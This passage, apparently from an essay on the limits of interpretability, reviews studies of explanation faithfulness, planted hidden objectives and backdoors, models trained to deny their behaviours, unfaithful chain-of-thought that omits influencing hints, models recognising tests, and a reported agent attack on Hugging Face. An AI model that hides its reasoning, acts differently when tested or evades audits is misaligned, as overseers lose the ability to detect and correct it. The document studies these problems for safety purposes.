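pairs. At one pair per second, a person working without a break would need about 1,500 years. There are nearly 5 million billion groups of three, and models in current use have many more neurons than GPT-2 XL.

The calculation exaggerates the difficulty in some ways. Most pairs probably have no joint effect worth describing, and researchers can read the direct connections between neurons from the weights. They can also trace a circuit for a particular prompt, as Arora and colleagues do, and examine only the neurons that mattered. Cammarata compares the work to a crossword, where each answer limits what the others can be, and thinks that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. He calls the most optimistic version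 of this idea highly speculative.

The crossword comparison addresses the serious problem that errors accumulate. If each description is right 97 per cent of the time and an explanation relies on fifty of them, the chance that all fifty are right is only 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent, assuming independent errors. Errors in a crossword are not independent, because a wrong answer soon clashes with its neighbours and the solver corrects it. Researchers can check a neuron's description against the neuron's connections in much the same way.

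A researcher who has explained a model's behavior on a thousand prompts still can't tell what remains unexplained on prompts nobody has tried. For example, the descriptions of a neuron for socks and a neuron for pointed objects may both be correct and fit everything around them, but researchers might not notice the neurons' joint effect until a prompt made them fire together.

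## How to tell a true explanation from a convincing one

Readers need a way to check claims that a neuron stands for pointed objects or that a model adds numbers by two routes at once. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what caused the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the person hearing it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it said it had carried the 1. That explanation was plausible but probably not faithful.

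A true explanation can be hard to tell from a convincing one. The ten-weight network, for example, finds the smaller of two numbers by subtraction, without sorting them. Someone who sees it pick 3 over 5 might think it picks the number closer to zero, but they could discover the mistake by testing it on −4 and 1, where it picks −4. If they thought instead that it puts the numbers in order and takes the first, they could not discover the mistake from its answers, because sorting gives the same answer for every pair of different numbers.

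To find this out, a researcher has to change something inside the network. For x = 3 and y = 5, neuron A holds 3 after the first step. If the researcher overwrites it with 10, the first output changes from 2 to −5. Someone who thinks the network computes y − x would have predicted this, because 5 − 10 = −5, while someone who thinks it sorts could have predicted which number it would pick, but not the −5.

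Nobody has an answer sheet like this for a language model. Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for interpretability researchers to make claims that others can reproduce and that evidence could refute. Several groups have gone further and tested whether the methods give true explanations in cases where someone can check.

### A processor with no secrets

One such test is to try a method on a machine that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Atari's early games console used an almost identical chip. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Engineers know what each part is for. Registers hold numbers, adders add them, and both are made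 of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviour. They removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage, and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game. These transistors do small jobs, such as part of an addition, that aren't specific to any game, but a researcher who did not know the chip might conclude that one of them was a Donkey Kong transistor.

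Other methods from neuroscience did little better. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the five examples in the paper is directly related to brightness. A statistical method for finding how regions influence each other got some connections right but missed an obvious one. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real, but finding them barely helped Jonas and Kording understand how the chip processes information.

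Ablation is the same experiment as removing a transistor, and a probe that detects a concept in a layer can mislead in the same way as the brightness result. The measurements on the chip were all correct, but it would have been a mistake to infer from them what a part is for.

Jonas and Kording caution that their result may not fully carry over to brains, which differ from processors in many ways. They also think that removing transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers who study language models are closer to that position, because activation patching lets them isolate a single difference between two prompts instead of only deleting parts of the model. The study is therefore strong evidence against inferring a part's function only from what happens when it is damaged, but much weaker evidence against circuit tracing, which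 Jonas and Kording did not try on the chip.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Few complicated machines are as well understood as the 6502 microprocessor, but anyone can fill a network with random weights to make one that has learned nothing. If a method gives the same explanations for this network as for a trained one, the explanations cannot be about anything the trained network learned.

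*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made this test well known. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. The researchers took a network that recognised objects, replaced its weights with random ones layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps as they went. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, did not change even as the network lost everything it had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. Two other methods passed, including the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output.

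The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that a network could only memorise the answers. Guided Backprop still highlighted the handwritten digit in a way that would have looked sensible to anyone inspecting the map. Looking at the maps was a poor check in general. With another method, integrated gradients, people could still make out the shape of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But when the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began.

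*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result of the weight test depends on the images. If a picture shows one bird on a plain background, almost any method will outline the bird, whatever the network is doing. When the test used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient passed. The case against Guided Backprop is therefore less clear than it seemed in 2018, since a method may fail the test because the images give it nothing to distinguish.

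For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described each feature, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted which words would activate it. In many cases the features of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained ones. When the researchers replaced the words with fresh noise each time, the scores dropped to about chance.

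A random network scrambles the same word in roughly the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on "Tuesday", and anyone can describe that feature perfectly. Heap and colleagues accept that such an autoencoder may be faithful to the little that a random network does. A high score for a feature's description is therefore no evidence that the feature reflects something the model learned. However, when they measured how many different words activated each feature, they found that features became less tied to single words in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but not in those of random models.

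Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction stayed at its random starting value throughout training. In another, the weights that determine when a feature is active stayed random. In a third, the directions could move only a limited distance from where they started. The table gives typical scores, on scales where 1 is perfect. The rows come from different types of autoencoder, so scores can be compared only within a row.

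| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random start | Directions random | Activation weights random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact without others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

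The third column is less damaging than it looks, because "near" allowed features to move up to about 37 degrees from their starting directions, a cosine of 0.8. A feature that moved that far can have a cosine of 0.6 with some other direction that was useful in training, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. These features could therefore have learned a great deal. The versions with truly random parts did clearly worse at rebuilding activations and at changing single facts, so those two tests do detect something that training adds. But random directions did as well as trained ones at detecting a concept with one feature. There were 73,728 features to choose from, and some of them will match almost any concept by chance.

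Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, with about twenty active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on these activations. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, normally a respectable score. But three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth found 43 per cent. An auditor looking for a rare and dangerous feature would have done badly with any of them. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not of the method itself.

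The standard tests of sparse autoencoders are themselves unreliable, so better evaluation will take some work. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, the suite that most researchers use. On two of them, autoencoders could score worse the longer they trained, so an untrained one might outscore a trained one. The others ranked very different autoencoders in roughly similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.44. But when the autoencoders differed in only one setting, as they usually do when a researcher is refining a design, the correlation fell to 0.08. On several tests, the top-scoring autoencoder depended on the random numbers used in training. The most reliable test uses 113 datasets, while an older version uses five, which suggests that testing on more datasets could fix some of these problems.

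### 45,000 explanations of one small network

Even if an explanation passes all these checks and predicts the network's behavior exactly, another explanation may do equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in a network small enough to search completely. They trained it to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and one output.

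A network can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or else b without a". To find out which one it uses, a researcher has to decide what each neuron computes, which means deciding which activations count as 0 and which as 1. For example, a hypothetical neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, computes OR if activations of 1 and 2 both count as 1, but AND if only 2 does.

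| a | b | Activation | Read as 1 if above 0.5 | Read as 1 if above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes "a or b" with the lower cutoff and "a and b" with the higher one, and both descriptions fit every possible input. In a reading of a whole circuit, each neuron's value must also follow from the values of the neurons before it. This requirement might still leave more than one reading.

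Méloux and colleagues found many explanations of how a network computed XOR that passed their tests. They first tested every possible circuit in the network by deleting everything outside it and checking whether what remained still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Then they took two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for places in the network where the intermediate steps might happen. A place counted as a match only if replacing its activations with those from another input changed the output just as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

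The problem was worse in larger networks. As the researchers widened the two middle layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. In one network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

In some respects, these counts make the problem look larger than it is. Two circuits that differ by a single connection count as different, though most people would regard them as the same explanation. The XOR network also has only four basic inputs, so an explanation is tested on very few cases. A circuit in a language model has to fit thousands of prompts, and many rival circuits will fail on some of them. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on up to four logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, perhaps because less of the network was idle. They acknowledge that large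 language models might not have this problem, but reasonably say that someone would have to show why.

Two explanations can predict a model's behaviour equally well, and how much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and this causes no practical problems. An engineer who wants to predict or adjust a model can likewise use any explanation that predicts well. The choice matters more to someone who wants to claim that a model refused a request *because* it recognised a danger. If an equally good explanation is that the model matched a few suspicious words, the two will make different predictions when someone phrases a dangerous request innocently. The best response is probably to write down the rival explanation and look for a prompt on which the two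 predictions differ.

A recent case shows that researchers can control a model's behaviour much better than they can explain it. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied an open model from Alibaba that carried out tasks on live websites. In about a third of its 2,071 actions, the model tried to use an option it had not been given, such as a search box that did not exist. A probe could give some warning of these errors before the model had written a word. Given one invented action and one valid one, it scored the invented one higher about 80 per cent of the time. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85 per cent of the invented actions and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones. At those rates, the number of errors in 1,000 actions would fall from 326 to about 96.

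By the pragmatic standard this is a success. But a minor change in how the prompt listed the available actions removed much of the effect, so what the direction represents depends partly on the format of the list. Adjusting the components that seemed responsible fixed at most 8.9 per cent of the errors. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that they have only a partial explanation of why the model invents actions. Someone who had stopped at the 85 per cent would probably have thought they had found the cause.

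### Searching for planted behaviours

Interpretability researchers can also train a model to have some odd or harmful behaviour, called a planted behaviour, and give the model to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is to see whether they find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can mark the investigators right or wrong.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted would score highly with reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even where those scores were mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

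The exercise shows that skilled people with full access can find a planted objective, but not that they needed to look inside the model to do so. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders to interpret the model, but they also tried to provoke the behaviour with unusual prompts and searched the training data, which included documents describing the reward models' supposed mistakes. Four teams are too few to separate the effects of these methods, particularly as the team without the weights also lacked the data.

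*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on a large enough scale to show differences between them. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in an open model from Meta, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each one by training the model on either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method, which made 56 models in total. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, it questioned the model at length and then submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

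| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

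The helper model's many varied prompts seem to have mattered most, because the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat without it. None of the three techniques requires access to the inside of the model being tested. Among the tools that do, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any kind of model. On average, the five internal tools did better than ordinary chat in one group, the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, where success rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent.

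This result is disappointing for interpretability, though the investigator was partly responsible. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool could turn up good evidence, the agent might use it too little, mistake noise for a clue, or fail to work out what the evidence meant. A human expert, or a stronger model than Haiku 4.5, might get more out of the same tools. The scoring was also lenient, since an auditor of a real model would have ten suspicions and nobody to confirm which of them, if any, was correct.

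The benchmark's results also give a strong reason to doubt that success on planted behaviours will carry over to behaviours nobody planted. How the researchers planted a behaviour greatly affected whether the agent could find it. On models trained with documents, the best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. On models trained with demonstrations it helped much less, and with the stricter training against confession it hardly helped at all. Since two deliberate ways of planting the same behaviour gave such different results, the results for a behaviour nobody planted could differ from both.

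Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than those that arose by themselves. Researchers plant a behaviour through brief extra training on one subject, which may leave concentrated traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple interpretability techniques could reveal what some document-trained models had been trained on. A behaviour that arose by itself may have built up gradually from many sources, as the flattery in GPT-4o may have done. Researchers also choose to plant behaviours they can describe in a sentence, and the investigators know that there is something to find.

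In some ways, planted faults are harder to find than ordinary ones. AuditBench's models were specially trained to deny what they were doing, while GPT-4o had no such training and flattered people so openly that users noticed within days. A method that fails on AuditBench might therefore still catch an ordinary fault. But a method that works only on models trained with documents gives an auditor little assurance that a model has no well-hidden fault.

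### The model's own account

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model. Many current models also produce one unprompted by writing a chain of thought, which is text that comes before the answer and looks like the reasoning behind it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a chain of thought as faithful if its steps match the reasoning the model actually used.

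In the earliest tests, researchers tampered with the model's chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after a crucial step is broken, the model cannot have depended much on that step. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models often reached the right answer despite such changes. The same paper reports an objection from Parcalabescu and Frank that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. They have a point, because a model might correct an inserted mistake after noticing it, which would suggest that it was attending to the text.

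A hint gives a cleaner test, because the researcher then knows one of the causes. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a remark that suggests the answer is C. If the model reliably switches from B to C, the remark caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models had used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. In most cases, then, someone reading the chain of thought would have seen a justification for the answer that omitted the hint's influence.

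The test covers only one cause, a hint planted by the researchers, and a hint in an exam question is an unusual thing to reason about. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* therefore looked for unfaithful reasoning in standard questions without hints. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers. If it says yes to both "Is the first river longer than the second?" and "Is the second river longer than the first?", and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one of those arguments did not decide the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better than others on this, but still produced unfaithful arguments. An earlier comparison described in *Lie to Me* also found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though it used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions.

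These results are evidence against treating the chain of thought as a full explanation, but it can still be useful. A model multiplying two eight-digit numbers usually needs to write down intermediate results and will get the answer wrong if someone deletes them, so the text is part of what causes the answer. The hint experiments mostly used short questions, which the model could have answered without writing anything. On long tasks, such as planning an attack on a computer system, a model probably has to write out more of its plan, so a person reading the text has a better chance of noticing it.

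Researchers use "monitorability" to mean the chance that someone checking a model's stated reasoning for a problem will find it. *Lie to Me* distinguishes this from faithfulness. Suppose a model recommends a supplier and gives three reasons, all of which influenced it, but omits that the supplier's page contained an instruction to recommend it. Everything in the text is true, but a person checking it for manipulation would find none. *Lie to Me* reports that monitorability differs sharply between models, so a company cannot assume that one model's results will hold for the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor.

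Investigators still rely on this kind of text when something goes wrong, because it is often the most readable evidence they have. For its August 2026 inquiry into the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew on the agents' written reasoning and their messages to one another. The messages have an advantage as evidence because other agents read them and could act on them. Investigators can check whether those agents then did what a message called for, even if it didn't give the sender's real reasons.

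## What interpretability cannot guarantee

When researchers fail to explain something a model does, the explanation they want may be impossible, it may take too long to compute, or they may not have found it yet. People who argue about the future of interpretability often don't distinguish between these cases. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to fund more research, because research can't produce an explanation that is impossible.

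### Proofs of impossibility

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave the best-known account of opacity in principle in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they do not know all the parts of it that matter for judging whether to accept its result. It is *essentially* opaque to them if, given the kind of being they are, they could never know all those parts. Humphreys was thinking mainly of computer simulations, which take more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime.

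A large language model performs roughly 100 billion multiplications for a single token, and a person checking one per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. This makes the model essentially opaque to a human only if most of those multiplications matter individually. Someone who knows that the ten-weight network computes y − x and x − y doesn't need to check its arithmetic for each new pair of numbers. Humphreys defined a limit in principle, but nobody has shown that it applies to language models.

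*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems too large for a competent person to examine from systems that nobody could understand even in principle. It puts learning systems in the second group because they determine part of their own programs. That explains why nobody understands a model when its training ends, but not why nobody could work it out afterwards. ARC, for example, worked out how its smallest networks function after training them.

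Rice's theorem, proved by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, establishes that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, suppose a checker could tell whether any program will ever print a certain password. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its printing turned off and then prints the password. The new program prints the password only if P eventually stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, but Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

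The theorem applies to programs that may run forever and use unlimited memory. A network of fixed size that reads a limited number of tokens always finishes its calculation and has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle a computer could test them all. In practice there are far too many, since prompts of only twenty tokens already allow 10^100 possibilities. The theorem applies more directly to an agent that can run its own programs and store unlimited data, but even there it only rules out a checker that works in every case. Engineers have proved that particular programs, including a compiler and the core of an operating system, meet their specifications. They did this largely by writing the programs with the proof in mind, which nobody can do with weights that come from training.

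A more recent theorem is about methods that people use on real models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that give each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. (They call a part of the input a "feature", which is a different use of the word from the one in sparse autoencoders.) The theorem covers methods that meet two conditions, as the popular SHAP and integrated gradients do:

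- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as its output for a blank input.
- Linearity: if someone adds two models together, the scores add together too.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that when the model could be any of a moderately rich class of functions, such a method may do no better than random guessing at some ordinary questions, including whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. In an invented example, two lenders score applicants by income alone, x, in tens of thousands of pounds. Model A computes x and model B computes 4x − x².

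| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the baseline, x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output for the applicant, x = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score that the method gives to income | 3 | 3 |
| Output if income rises to x = 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 |

Because income is the only input, completeness requires the method to attribute the whole difference of 3 to it in both models. An applicant who wants to know whether earning more would help gets the same explanation from both lenders, although a higher income would help with one and hurt with the other. Anyone who can run the model at an income of 3.5 can see whether the higher income helps. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then considering running the model many times.

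The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, activation patching or circuit tracing. The gradient correctly gives slopes of 1 and −2 in this example, but it does not meet the completeness condition. The theorem also applies only to what a method can establish without further knowledge of the model. Someone who knew that both lenders used a straight line could safely rely on the scores.

### Answers that would take too long to compute

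In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the computation needed to find a circuit grows with the size of the network. Suppose a researcher wants to find the smallest set of neurons that can reproduce a network's output on its own. A network of only 100 neurons has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets. A computer testing a billion sets per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

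Adolfi and colleagues prove that for many such questions, no method can be both fast and correct on every network, even if it avoids testing every set. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Many of the questions stay hard even if the researcher accepts an approximate answer, or if certain aspects of the network or circuit are small. The proofs assume standard conjectures in computer science, such as P ≠ NP, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. They cover networks made only of ordinary layers of neurons. Transformers contain such layers along with attention, so there is little reason to expect transformers to be easier to analyze.

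Some more modest questions are tractable, such as finding a working circuit in which at least one part is essential. A researcher can switch off neurons one after another until the output changes, then restore the last one. In a network of 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 tests, though the circuit may still contain many parts that do nothing useful.

The usual reply is that these are worst-case results. They show that some networks are hard to analyse, but trained networks may be easier. Similarly, chip designers regularly use software to solve logic problems with millions of variables, although the general problem is as hard in the worst case as many of those that Adolfi and colleagues studied. The software succeeds because real designs have structure that it can use. The circuits that researchers have found in language models are some evidence that trained networks have helpful structure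 too.

I think this reply is right about ordinary research and weaker about guarantees.

 

An interpretability method that usually works is not guaranteed to work in a particular case. A researcher who finds a working circuit of 200 neurons cannot tell whether a circuit of 20, or a quite different circuit, would also work.

Someone could also deliberately build a model that is hard to inspect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest company that trains a model for a client and plants a backdoor in it, which lets the company choose the output by making a secret change to any input. For one simple type of network, the paper proves that no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and training data, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The proof does not extend to language models,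 and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a backdoor by accident. But the proof refutes the general claim that anyone with full access to a network could find whatever its maker had hidden there.

### What a short explanation leaves out

Even if researchers could compute any explanation they liked, a person would still have to be able to understand it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make this point central to their case against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubt that anyone can reduce a terabyte-sized model to something short enough for a person to grasp.

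A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. An explanation the length of a 100,000-word book takes up about 600 kilobytes, or roughly one byte for every 330,000 in the model. There are far more possible settings of the weights than possible books of that length, so many different models must have the same explanation, and some of them will behave differently in ways that it does not mention.

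This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour and training reaches only a tiny fraction of them. The more serious concern is that the book could omit something that matters, as a short description of ARC's trained two-number network does. "It finds the smaller number" is almost always correct, but it leaves out the difference of one part in 2,000 that accounts for the network's errors.

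Defenders of interpretability reply that every scientific explanation leaves things out. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, and physicists can predict its pressure from its density and temperature without tracking any molecule. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* makes a similar argument from biology, where scientists have come to understand complex systems by studying them at several levels of abstraction. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but it concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will eventually be able to explain.

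Hendrycks and Hiscott accept much of this reply and use it to support a different research programme. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, and argue that researchers should start from high-level patterns spread across many neurons instead of building up from small parts. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, called representation engineering. The dispute is more about which level to study than about whether to look inside. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that mechanistic research has produced little of practical use in more than a decade, which was a fair criticism in May 2025. Probes, the most common internal method in live products, support their position because they look for a chosen concept without explaining how the model computes it.

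The comparison with air is weak for both programmes because physicists can calculate how much the omitted detail matters, and nobody can do this for a language model. The pressure of a litre of air, for example, varies by less than one part in 100 billion as its molecules move around, because their individual effects average out. Air also has no equivalent of a person writing a jailbreak, who searches for exactly those inputs on which the omitted detail makes a difference. A short explanation may therefore be good enough for typical use and still fail against an attacker.

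### Why finding nothing proves little

People who want to know whether a model is deceptive usually begin by testing its behaviour. The rule that n clean tests leave a possible failure rate of about 3/n comes from a short calculation. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in 10,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

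(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / 10,000 ≈ 3 / 10,000

If people use the model a billion times a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that it is. To bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need about 3 billion clean tests, equal to three days of real use.

If a model can recognise tests and behaves well only during them, the bound does not apply to real use, no matter how many tests the developer runs. Amodei compares using behavioural tests to detect deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable.

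Some evidence suggests that models recognise tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from the method that turns activations into text. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions showed signs 16 per cent of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this in its output. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1 per cent in real conversations.

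When an interpretability method finds no problem in a model, how reassuring that is depends on how often the method detects problems that exist. Anthropic measured this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which researchers had planted a hidden motive. The motive led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. With a new interpretability tool, auditors without access to the training data identified the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent with other tools, but they still failed at least 85 per cent of the time.

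Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden motive, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method finds a real motive with probability s, then after a clean audit the chance that the model has one is

0.1 × (1 − s) / (0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9)

| Chance that the method finds a real motive (s) | Chance of a hidden motive after a clean audit |
|---|---|
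| 3% | 9.7% |
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

At 15 per cent, the audit has hardly changed anything. At 99 per cent it would be very informative, so finding nothing can be good evidence that nothing is there if the method is good enough. But researchers can measure s only on motives they planted themselves, which may be easier or harder to find than others. Coverage is also limited. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the search had covered at most 3 per cent of the model's concepts.

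### The goal for 2027

Amodei set the field's most ambitious public target in April 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models, much like an MRI scan. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

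It is hard to say exactly how close Anthropic is to detecting most of the problems a model might have, because nobody has a complete list of them. The May 2026 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set a narrower goal. By 1 October, Anthropic would use interpretability research in assessing its models' conduct and would check its methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave.

On 19 October, Anthropic reported that all its recent system cards included evidence from interpretability. It had also done exercises with misbehaving models, though less extensively than intended. It then retired the goal in its current form while it considered which goals would do most for alignment, and the 2027 target is not in the updated roadmap. Interpretability has become a regular part of Anthropic's testing, but a success rate of 12 to 15 per cent at detecting a planted motive is far from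 reliable. According to the same roadmap, AI systems might be able to automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so Amodei's worry about timing now looks better founded than his target.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied to Amodei within weeks, in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He had once seen interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. He now thought that neither interpretability nor any other known method was likely to provide them for very capable systems. The tools are imperfect, and a researcher who finds no deception has no good way to show that they haven't missed it. Nanda later added a note that Amodei had not quite claimed that interpretability was the only reliable path, so they disagree mostly about how reliable the methods can become.

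Nanda still thinks interpretability is useful as one layer of protection among several. Suppose a company uses three checks, each of which misses 20 per cent of deceptive models. If the checks fail independently, only 0.8 per cent (0.2³) of deceptive models get past all three. If they all fail on the same models, 20 per cent do. An internal method is a valuable extra layer because it may fail for different reasons from a behavioural test. For example, a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, and its activations may reveal that recognition.

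His team's later "pragmatic" programme follows from this view. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues, including Nanda, had defined understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. The pragmatic researchers mostly pursue the practical goals, and success on a chosen task does not show how the network will behave on arbitrary inputs.

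Other researchers still seek fuller explanations. None of the theorems above shows that they should stop, and the evidence so far does not settle the matter. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the dangerous failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

### When other AI systems write the explanations

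Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West warned in a 2026 editorial that human understanding is falling behind. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they are concerned partly that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems in "recursive cycles that can outpace human understanding". They want people to keep enough insight for meaningful oversight, but do not ask them to understand every parameter. They think even partial understanding can help catch risks before they become too deeply embedded to undo.

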